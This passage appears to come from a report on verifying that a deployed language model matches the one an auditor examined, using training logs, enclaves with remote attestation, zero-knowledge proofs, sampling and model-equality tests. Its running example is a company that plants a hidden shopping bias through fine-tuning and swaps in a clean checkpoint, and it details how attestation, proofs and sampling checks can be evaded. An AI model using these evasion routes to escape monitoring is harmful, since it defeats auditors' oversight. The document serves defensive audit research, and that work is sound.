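The verifier also has to see the training data, code and weights, which companies regard as trade secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest that she could receive only hashes and run the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data and verify developers' claims that they use only its data. An auditor could then get her reference copy of the data from the trust instead of the company she is investigating.

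### Retraining that matches exactly

Tern's few thousand tainted conversations would be a tiny share of its base training data but could be a large share of the data in one round of fine-tuning. An auditor might be able to repeat that round in full. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to compare the repeated run with the original exactly. The method is "optimistic" because the customer accepts a model unless an auditor challenges it.

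The auditor repeats the training, hashes her checkpoints and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, as the developer has already done. If the roots of the two trees match, the developer followed the declared procedure. If they differ, the two sides work down their trees to find the last checkpoint on which they agree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then decide who is right by rerunning only the training between that checkpoint and the next.

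This only works if honest runs produce exactly the same weights, and runs on different chips normally don't. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different chips divide long sums among their processing units in different ways, and the rounding differences accumulate over thousands of training steps.

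Srivastava and colleagues have the developer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the final weights need and round after each operation. This removes most of the differences between their results, but not when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor copies that choice when her result falls on the other side.

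With this log, three types of NVIDIA chip produced identical weights for an image classifier and for a fine-tuned GPT-2. The auditor had to correct about 20 to 25 roundings per training step. The method made training 20% to 40% slower for the developer and 30% to 70% slower for the auditor. The log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, less than a hundredth of the storage needed to save the weights at every step.

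A dishonest developer could choose some of the roundings to its own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let the developer pick only from a set of nearly identical models, all trained on the declared data, so it could not add a backdoor of its choice. The bigger uncertainty is whether the method works at the scale of Tern, which has about 600 times as many weights as their GPT-2 model. Srivastava and colleagues leave training spread over many chips to future work.

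If Tern's company submitted the true record of the tainted fine-tuning, the auditor could read the conversations about the sister company and would have little need to retrain anything. A dishonest company would do better to submit the true record of a different model.

### A genuine record of the wrong checkpoint

A sibling of Tern that never saw the tainted conversations would pass every check on its training history, because the company really did train it as described. To identify it as a cleaned checkpoint, the auditor needs records of the company's other models.

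The auditor could ask for a complete list of branches. The company would log each checkpoint it saves and may use again, recording its hash, its parent's hash, and its purpose. If the log shows a base model from March and two versions fine-tuned from it in April, and the company hands over only one of those versions in June, the auditor can ask what happened to the other and insist on examining it too.

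The dates also limit which checkpoints the company can substitute. If it announced its release candidate in April and learned of the audit in May, it cannot present a checkpoint created in late May as that candidate. Committing to a checkpoint before it learns of the audit also stops the company from picking whichever variant looks most innocent, unless it has guessed the auditor's tests. But a company that planned the deception early enough could log the clean branch on time and leave out the tainted one.

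Records of how the company used its chips might reveal the missing branch. Suppose the company has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If its declared training runs used 610,000 and its records show 40,000 idle hours, it has to explain the other 70,000. The company writes these records too, so Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes having the chips keep their own. His aim is to let governments verify that nobody is breaking agreed rules on large training runs.

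In Shavit's plan, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would have to match the hash of every snapshot to a declared training record, and could use methods like proof-of-learning to show the record was genuine. Governments would track chips from the factory so companies could not hide any, and inspectors would check a random sample of them. If 2% of a company's chips held snapshots from an undeclared run, inspectors who examined 150 chips would have about a 5% chance of finding none of those snapshots.

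That would work much better against a secret base model than against a secret round of fine-tuning. Suppose the company trained Tern on 10 trillion tokens and the tainted round used 10 million. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the tainted round took about a millionth as much, too little for any realistic account to detect. A few chips could complete it between two snapshots. Shavit says that his framework does not cover small-scale training, and that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

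### Testing whether two models are related

A model's weights contain some evidence of its ancestry. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) devised statistical tests of whether two models started from the same random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small processing units, and shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's answers. Units in the same position in two models should therefore resemble each other only by chance if the models had separate random starts, but the resemblance usually survives training if one model descends from the other.

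The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the paired units have the same index number. With five units, all five index numbers would match by chance once in 120 tries. With thousands of units, even a partial alignment is very strong evidence that the models are related. The test gives a p-value, the probability of an alignment at least this strong if the models were unrelated.

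Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. It still linked one model to its ancestor after a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third as many as in the ancestor's original training.

These p-values are exact under certain assumptions about training, but a developer could disguise a model's ancestry by rearranging its units. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version of the test that aligns the units before comparing them. It also works on models of different designs and can identify which layers one model took from another. Its output is not a provably exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs. The output was close to zero for every related pair they tried, including some in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch.

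Tern's auditor could use these tests to check the company's list of branches. If the company claimed that the submitted model descended from the base model it had logged in March, a finding of no relation would contradict the claim. The tests would expose a replacement trained from a separate random start, even one trained to imitate Tern's answers, because they classify such copies as independent. They would not expose the clean sibling, because it does descend from the logged base model. The tests also need both sets of weights, so the auditor cannot apply them to a model she can reach only through the company's public service.

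## Can hardware show that the audited weights are producing the answers?

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of their memory and sign a statement identifying it. If Tern's company served its model from such a processor, an auditor or a customer could remotely check what was running there without receiving the weights.

The sealed area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), its hardware blocks outside access to its memory, even by the machine's operating system. Debugging tools do not work inside it, so nobody can watch or alter the program while it runs. The enclave can also produce a signed document showing that it is running the expected code.

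Cloud companies sell enclaves mainly for privacy. A hospital, for example, can send patient records to a model on rented computers without letting the computers' owner read them. Tern's auditor is more interested in the signed document, although the secrecy may make the company more willing to cooperate.

### From start-up to signature

In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, and a distant party checks the statement. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the first program to run and then of each further layer of basic software. At Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, the processor measures the firmware and then the kernel, the core of the operating system. The machine then checks its configuration file against a hash in the kernel's start-up instructions.

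The chip signs these measurements with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a key that the company fuses into each GPU at the factory and never exposes to software. A large model needs both a CPU and GPUs, so a customer has to check both. According to an ACM Queue account of NVIDIA's H100, the GPU goes through its own measured start-up, opens a secure link to the CPU's enclave and produces its own signed report.

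The AI company Cohere launched an enclave service for business customers in September 2026. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, part of the service's documentation, sets out how a customer's software checks a machine with an AMD processor:

1. Software inside the enclave creates a pair of encryption keys, and the private key never leaves.
2. The customer's software sends the enclave a fresh random number.
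3. The hardware signs a report that covers the measurements and the enclave's public key and answers the random number.
4. The customer's software checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the measurements against a list of approved values. NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU's part.
5. If everything matches, the software encrypts the question with the public key, so that only an attested enclave can read it.

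The random number stops the company from reusing an old report made when the machine ran different software. The public key ties the report to the connection. Without it, the company could show a genuine report from one machine and send answers from another. On machines with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the report and issues a pass valid for a few minutes. Intel (2026) also offers a combined check of the CPU and the NVIDIA GPUs attached to it.

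Cohere itself publishes the list of approved measurements, in signed releases. This suits a customer mainly worried about the cloud operator, but Tern's auditor would have to make her own list. She would need the source code, a way to rebuild the program and get the same measurements, and time to read the code, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't reveal what it does. If Tern's server software forwarded every question about shoes to another model, its report would still be genuine. Cohere's documentation acknowledges that attested code still has to be trustworthy, and describes the code as open and reproducible. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported on launch day that the company had not yet published its full serving software but planned to.

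### Weights arrive after the measurement

The server loads Tern's 140 gigabytes of weights from disk after the processor has taken its measurements. An ordinary attestation report could therefore be the same whether the server loads the audited model or a different one.

Tinfoil (2026) describes its own solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. The company divides the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and computes a Merkle tree over them. A model of Tern's size would have about 34 million blocks and one 32-byte root hash. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the kernel's start-up instructions, which the processor measures. dm-verity, a standard Linux component, then checks each block against the root hash as the server reads it, and the read fails if even one bit is wrong.

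The signed report then covers the weights indirectly, because it identifies both the expected root hash and the software that enforces it. By Tinfoil's own measurements, the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the file size, and loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. The checks don't slow the answers, since they end once the weights are in the GPU's memory.

Anyone can download a public model's weights, compute the root hash and compare it with the one in the report. For a private model, Tinfoil's customers can only confirm that the root hash is the same every time. An auditor could compute the root hash from the file she examined and publish it with her findings, so that customers could compare it with the one in the report.

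Other services may not cover the weights in this way. Cohere lists the firmware, kernel, inference workload, container policy and GPU software among the things it measures. Weights aren't on the list, though the "inference workload" might include them, so a customer who wanted to know which model was answering would have to ask Cohere.

Another common design protects the weights without identifying them to the public. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model's owner encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to an enclave that has passed attestation. This protects the owner against theft by ensuring that only approved software can read the weights. But a dishonest owner could still encrypt a different model and release the key for that one.

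### An audit inside the enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to link a particular audit to the answers that users later receive. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and test data. At the start of each stage, an enclave then attests to its software and publishes a new public key, which the other parties use to encrypt their uploads.

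The optional first stage compresses a model too large for the audit enclave. Tern's company would upload the encrypted weights, and the enclave would decrypt them, round them to 4 bits and hash both versions. The hardware would sign a statement linking the two hashes, and the enclave would publish it and return the compressed file to the company encrypted. Anyone who knows the original's hash could then confirm that the second hash belongs to its compressed version, which ordinary hashes alone can't show.

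In the second stage, the company uploads the compressed model and the auditor uploads her tests, and neither can see the other's upload. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in the tests or the model from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces one overall result. The hardware signs a statement that binds this result to the hashes of the model and the tests, and the enclave publishes the result and the signed statement in a transparency log.

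In the last stage, which serves the public, a new enclave downloads the published statements and includes them in its own attestation. The company uploads its model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match the one on record. A user encrypts her question for the enclave and gets back an answer with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result. Because nobody outside the enclave can read or change the question, the company can't add hidden instructions to it on the way. Any system prompt would have to be part of the software the enclave runs, where an auditor could look for it.

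The steps support the three claims about Tern to different degrees:

| Step | What the signed statement establishes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | One file is the compressed version of another | Deployment claim, if the company audits one version and serves the other |
| Audit | A particular file got a particular result on particular tests | Evidence claim, as far as the tests can detect the behaviour |
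| Publication | The result belongs to that file and no other | Candidate claim, weakly, since the company still chose the file |
| User's question | The recorded model produced this answer | Deployment claim for this answer, and with it most of the candidate claim |

Suppose the company submits Tern's clean sibling for the audit. It gets a good result, but it can attach that result only to the sibling's answers. Users of the attested service would then get a model without the bias, which is what the audit was meant to ensure.

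The hardware does much less for the evidence claim. Because the company can't see the tests, it can't train Tern to pass those exact questions, but the hardware doesn't make the tests better at finding a hidden bias. Schnabl and colleagues ran only benchmarks, but their design does not appear to rule out white-box methods, since the auditor's code runs alongside the weights and could record activations or fine-tune a copy. However, the auditor would have to write all the code in advance and would get back a single overall result, whereas Tern's auditor spent three weeks in the secure room and could follow up whatever looked odd.

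The protocol also allows the company to have the compressed model audited and then serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation. In their comparison of compression levels, a 4-bit model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts and an 8-bit model to 11, so average behaviour barely changed. This offers little assurance about rare behaviour. Rounding the weights could weaken a bias that only a few questions trigger, making the audited version look cleaner than the one in use. An auditor would do better to insist that the company serve the exact file she tested.

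### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and replies to potentially toxic messages. The enclave had no access to a GPU, so the model ran on a CPU. They compared it with the same compressed model on an ordinary CPU and with the uncompressed model on a GPU:

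| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that is the ratio of the ordinary CPU's cost to the GPU's. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary CPU, and it cost 2.2 times as much per token mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The GPU also scored better on the multiple-choice questions, but the difference has little to do with enclaves because the GPU ran the full-precision model with different settings.

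At 1.84 tokens a second, a typical summary of 38 tokens took about 20 seconds. That is too slow for a commercial service with many customers but fast enough for an auditor. In three weeks she could generate about 3.3 million tokens for less than $200, although a model of Tern's size would be slower and more expensive.

### Enclaves with GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on suitable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times, but noted that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Both the overhead and the size limit have since improved a great deal.

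NVIDIA released the first version of its GPU protection in 2023. It later announced a mode that protects each of its eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers as one unit but leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. The newer Blackwell generation supports eight GPUs with encrypted links. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to VentureBeat, this system, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, was the first to offer rack-wide protection.

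A company like Tern's would no longer need to compress its model for the audit. A single B200, a Blackwell chip, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold Tern's original 140-gigabyte model.

Several groups have measured how much the protection slows a model down:

| Source | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger inputs and batches |
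| NVIDIA's own tests | Blackwell Ultra | 1.0–7.5% on a model with 397 billion weights |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Up to eight B200s | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

Chrapek and Copik work at ETH Zurich, while Asad and Grunseid work for the vendor Confidential.ai. Chrapek and Copik found that the slowdown on the H100 is high when the GPU has little work to do at a time and falls as inputs and batches grow. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

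Asad and Grunseid's results vary widely because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the CPU sends the GPU, so the slowdown depends on how many it sends separately. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 instructions for every step in which the model produced new tokens, and encryption added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.51. In a simplified version of the task, encryption made the GPU 2.4 times slower when the CPU sent its instructions one by one, but only 4% slower when it bundled them together.

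A developer could in principle also train inside enclaves, so that the hardware signs a record of how each checkpoint was produced. Asad and Grunseid found that training was 10% to 13% slower on eight protected GPUs, but they measured only the slowdown and assumed that the protection works.

### Trust in the chip maker

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's key and the parts of the chip that take the measurements. Schnabl and colleagues concede that everyone who uses their protocol must trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon for their prototype.

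Outsiders cannot easily check whether this trust is justified. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a system whose only open-source component is part of the GPU's driver software. The paper reconstructs the rest from scattered documents, experiments and, in places, informed guesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) adds that NVIDIA fitted the protection onto older components, which made the system more complex and its security guarantees harder to reason about. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for its GPUs and runs the online service that compares the GPUs' reports with them.

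A chip maker would have little to gain from helping Tern's company hide a preference for certain shops. An honest mistake in a closed component seems more likely. As a partial remedy, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can decide which attestation to trust. A false result would then have to get past every manufacturer the reader relies on. But the weights and tests would be less safe, because a flaw in any one system could leak them.

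### When the suspect owns the machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between the model's owner, the user and the service provider that runs the machines. They make the provider responsible for ensuring that nobody compromises the hardware's signing keys. If Tern's company runs its own data centre, it is both the provider responsible for the keys and the party under suspicion.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections on current Intel and AMD processors, and SecurityWeek reported that this also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) restated the company's position that its products are not meant to withstand this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix, for the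 same reason.

This position is defensible for a product whose typical customer rents machines in a guarded building and mostly fears hackers or a curious administrator. But it leaves out the opponent Tern's auditor must consider. Schnabl and colleagues' design, published some months earlier, relied on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access. That assumption no longer looks safe on Intel and AMD machines in the suspect's own building.

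The auditor could require the company to use machines in someone else's data centre. An attestation report normally identifies the code but not the location of the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes combining the report with evidence from a separate security chip, so that a distant party can verify that the enclave runs on a particular machine in a trusted data centre. Rezabek built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors. Tern's company would then need help from the cloud provider's staff to reach the hardware. However, the auditor would depend on the honesty of the provider, which earns money from Tern's company.

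Many large developers run their own data centres and may refuse to move. The auditor would then need some physical check on the machines, such as posting guards, fitting seals or dismantling sample chips, as Brundage and colleagues envisage for their highest level of assurance.

### Answers from outside the enclave

Tern's company could run the audited weights in ten enclaves and a biased model on a hundred ordinary servers. Every report from the ten enclaves would still be genuine, so attestation protects only those users whose software requires a valid report before it sends a question.

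Cohere has its customers run the checking program on their own systems, and the program will not connect if the evidence is invalid. Cohere also shows a verification badge in its app, but warns that the badge does not prove anything about the machine that served a particular request. People who use a chatbot through a web page cannot check as reliably as Cohere's business customers, because the page comes from the company they would be checking.

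It also matters how often the checks happen. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. When Cohere launched its service, Kerner could not establish whether verification happened once or with every request. Cohere's documentation states that the customer's software checks the evidence before each session and that every response carries a certificate. An auditor would prefer this to a single check at start-up, because a customer who got a suspicious answer could keep the certificate as evidence of where the answer came from.

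If the company had promised to serve everyone from enclaves, Tern's auditor could open ordinary accounts and look for answers that lack a valid certificate. One such answer would show a breach, and she would not have to prove that the biased model behaved differently. But a company that recognised her accounts could send all their requests to the enclaves.

She could also compare totals. If the enclaves signed 40 million answers in a month and the company billed its customers for 50 million, 10 million came from outside the enclaves. The billing records belong to the company, but investors and tax authorities also rely on them, so falsifying them is riskier than falsifying a training log. They would not include answers to free accounts or the company's own staff.

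## Can a cryptographic proof replace trusted hardware?

A cryptographic proof can tie an answer to a specific set of weights without anyone having to trust a chip maker or the people with physical access to the servers. The company first publishes a commitment to Tern's weights. When a user sends a question, the company returns an answer with a proof that it holds weights matching the commitment, and that running an agreed program with those weights on the question gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof later without seeing the weights. If the program picks words at random, the statement being proved must also fix the random numbers, or the company could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked.

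A company can always produce a valid proof of a true statement but has practically no chance of producing one for a false statement. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof. An auditor who holds the weights can check that they match the commitment, which links her findings to every answer the company later proves came from those weights.

### From a model to a list of equations

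The proof software turns each step of the model's run into equations between whole numbers. Addition and multiplication are easy to express this way, but division and rounding take more work. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use this equation to prove that *a* divided by *c* rounds to *b*:

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, where *r* is at least 0 and less than 2*c*

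For 17 divided by 5, the company supplies *b* = 3 and *r* = 9, and both sides equal 39. If it claimed that the answer was 4, *r* would have to be −1, which is out of range.

A large model produces too many equations to check one by one, so the software packs them into polynomials and tests these at random points. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. For example, *x*² and 2*x* + 3 are equal only when *x* is −1 or 3, so they will almost certainly differ at a random value from a range of trillions. The company must commit to its polynomials before it learns the test point. In practice, a hash of the commitment usually determines the point, so the auditor does not have to take part.

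The arithmetic also wraps around, like the hours on a clock. In the proof system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), it wraps at about 2.1 billion. An equation could hold in this wrapped arithmetic but be false in ordinary arithmetic, which would let a dishonest developer change the computation. Solberg therefore also proves that the numbers in these equations stay too small to wrap around.

### A benchmark score attached to the weights

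In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use cryptographic proofs to link a published test score to later answers. The company runs the model on each test question, proves each result and publishes the proofs together with a hash of the weights. A user who later gets a suspicious answer can challenge the company to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. Proving is slow, so the company can send the answer at once and the proof later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

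The largest language model tested had 250,000 weights. Proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte key file, while checking the proof took less than three seconds. A 100-token answer would need 100 proofs, or 77 hours of computing, although several machines could share the work. A proof for an image generator with four times as many weights took 142 seconds, because proving time depends on the number of operations the model performs.

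Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' scheme covers more than test scores. The company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The auditor then chooses any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof that it computed the function correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the resources needed for proof of training in language models with up to 13 billion weights.

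The tests used image classifiers and a film recommender. It cost $0.42 to check whether the recommender ranked an item suspiciously low if the estimate had to be within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 if it had to be within 1 point. A search for copyrighted pictures among about 1,000 training images cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommender twice to see how a change in its inputs would affect the recommendations.

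The function could in principle be a white-box test. Tern's auditor might ask for the average difference between Tern's activations and its ancestor's, and the company could prove the result without showing her either file. As with an audit inside an enclave, she would have to write each test without seeing the weights, and each proof would add to the cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that their scheme does not protect against manipulated training data. A proof of training would not expose Tern's tainted conversations, because the company did train on them.

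### The largest models so far

Proof systems can now handle models more than a million times as large as the one South and colleagues used. Solberg compares his system, Sable, with several others, including FlashProve, which Anthropic developed in 2026:

| System | Model | Weights | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 1 token | 46 minutes | Yes |
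| zkLLM, 2024 | Largest model tested | 13 billion | One run | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, about 16 billion of them used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The hardware and the exact claims differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most likely continuation of a 1,024-token text, while Sable checks every token of a reply, including any random choices. Proving time also depends heavily on the system and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large, a much older and smaller model, took nearly nine minutes on an ordinary processor.

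Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. An enclave slows a well-configured model by only a few per cent, so a company could feasibly run every answer through one. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

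All four systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers or other fixed-precision values. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Many of the differences may be harmless, since two related models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad knowledge test. But the proofs apply only if the company serves the whole-number version, and the auditor should examine that version too. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that commercial services do not run such versions, so an honest company might be unable to prove an answer that its ordinary software produced.

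A proof also moves some of the trust from the chip maker to the people who write the proof software. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers had a computer check the mathematical proof that their protocol is secure, but they only tested the program that implements it. An error in the program that verifies proofs could cause it to accept a false one, though outsiders can inspect that program more easily than the inside of a chip.

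### Checking a random sample

If Tern's company served 50 million answers a month, proving all of them at Sable's price would cost $3.2 million. Proving 300 would cost about $19, or perhaps twice that for a model of Tern's size. The company could therefore commit to every answer and wait for the auditor to choose a few at random. If a share *p* of the answers is false and she checks *k* of them, the probability that the cheating escapes is

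(1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only one answer in a thousand is false, 300 checks find none of the false answers 74% of the time, and she would need about 3,000 checks to reduce that to about 5%. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the steps within a computation. Its system, AFTune, is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and run it. AFTune divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The company saves the values that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes, and an enclave then recomputes each chosen block from its saved inputs and compares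 the results. AFTune checks the model's answers the same way, but treats each answer as a single step.

AFTune made fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower for models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. The system still relies on trusted hardware because the customer is not allowed to see the weights, so the enclave has to do the checking. But the enclave needs to hold only one block at a time, so it can run on an ordinary processor, and the GPUs need no protection.

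The formula works only if *p* is the share of false blocks, and a dishonest developer has some control over that share. Suppose Tern's computation has 20 blocks per answer and the company falsifies 1% of its answers. If a different model produces those answers, all their blocks are false, and the company has a 5% chance of escaping detection when the auditor checks 300 random blocks. If only one block in each of those answers is false, *p* falls to 0.05% and the chance of escape rises to 86%. The auditor would do better to check every block in 300 random answers, although this takes 6,000 checks.

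The comparison must also allow for rounding differences between machines. Jin and colleagues found that with a common 16-bit number format, these differences were large enough to hide meaningful tampering with an answer. They recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers, which is more than many services use.

Sampling can also work without an enclave. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only those along random paths through the model. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But each proof also contains the weights along the chosen path, so the company reveals a small part of its model each time.

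Song's proposal combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and works with the ordinary arithmetic of commercial services. So far, Song has proved whole runs only on models much smaller than Tern. By default, the system guarantees only that less than half of the computation and less than half of the generated words are wrong. Lowering both limits to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The default limits make sense against a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, because that changes nearly all of the computation. Tern's company might need to change only the name of a shop, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

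### Committing before the test exists

A company can correctly prove a test result that does little to predict how its model will behave in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could certify a model as more than 99% accurate on the audit data even though it scored below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. Most earlier schemes prove a claim about a fixed set of test questions, which the provider may know before it commits to a model. Six of the nine schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

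They therefore propose a stronger definition of security. An honest provider with a good model should pass, the provider should not be able to switch models after committing, and the audit should not reveal the model. These three requirements come from ordinary commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The new requirement is that a model which falls clearly short on the whole population of possible questions should very probably fail, however the provider made it. Luck and colleagues prove that a simple protocol achieves this:

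1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh questions at random from the population she cares about and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on those questions.

The auditor can test only a sample, so the definition allows a margin of error. Let *t* be her target error rate, δ the margin and *n* the number of questions. The model passes if its error rate on the sample is at most *t* + δ. A model whose true error rate is at most *t* fails with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²). The same bound applies to the probability that a model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ passes.

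Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and uses 10,000 questions with a margin of 2 percentage points. The model passes if it gets no more than 7% of them wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% then has less than a 0.07% chance of passing. Halving the margin to 1 point would take 40,000 questions, and the proof would require more computation.

The provider sees the test questions in the second step, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them on the provider's next model. An enclave can avoid this problem by running the tests without showing them to the provider. Public benchmarks are unsuitable under either method because the provider can prepare for them before it commits.

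Luck and colleagues work out the protocol for accuracy and for one measure of fairness between groups. They could not extend it to an existing scheme for proving that training protected people's privacy, because the provider, not the auditor, chooses the training data. Having each person sign their own record might solve this by preventing the provider from secretly duplicating it, but they leave the design of such a system to future work.

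### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of inference supports the deployment claim for each answer it covers. Like a matching hash, it can't show whether the weights contain a hidden bias. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

Even the stronger protocol certifies only an average over the questions the auditor sampled. Suppose 2% of Tern's users ask about shopping, and the auditor draws her questions from everything that users ask. Tern could steer all of those shoppers to the sister company and, if its other answers were good, have an error rate of 2%, well below her target of 5%. The measured rate would be even lower if she didn't count biased recommendations as errors. A recommendation for a decent pair of running shoes might look correct to her unless she compared the shops that Tern recommended across many answers.

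## Can an auditor detect a substituted model from its answers?

An auditor who has had white-box access to Tern has a reference copy of the model, which its customers lack. After the release, she can ask the public service and the audited copy the same questions and compare the answers. If the company deployed different weights, or gave her a cleaned checkpoint in June, the two sets of answers should differ.

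To make this comparison, she needs the audited file again after the release, and the company may let her use it only in the secure room. She could go back there, check the hash to confirm that the file is the same one, and run her questions on a machine she trusts. She needs less help to get answers from the released model, because anyone can open an account and ask Tern a question.

### Comparing two sets of answers

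Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so even the same model seldom gives the same long answer twice. An equality test allows for this by checking statistically whether a service's answers come from a given reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several answers to each prompt from both sources. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then computed

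D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

Here S is the average similarity between pairs of answers from the sources in brackets. Suppose the auditor asks twice where to buy running shoes. Her copy answers "try the market" and "try the arcade", and the service answers "visit the outlet" and "visit our outlet". The two answers from each source have two words in common, but answers from different sources have half a word in common on average. D is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sources ran the same model, D would be zero on average.

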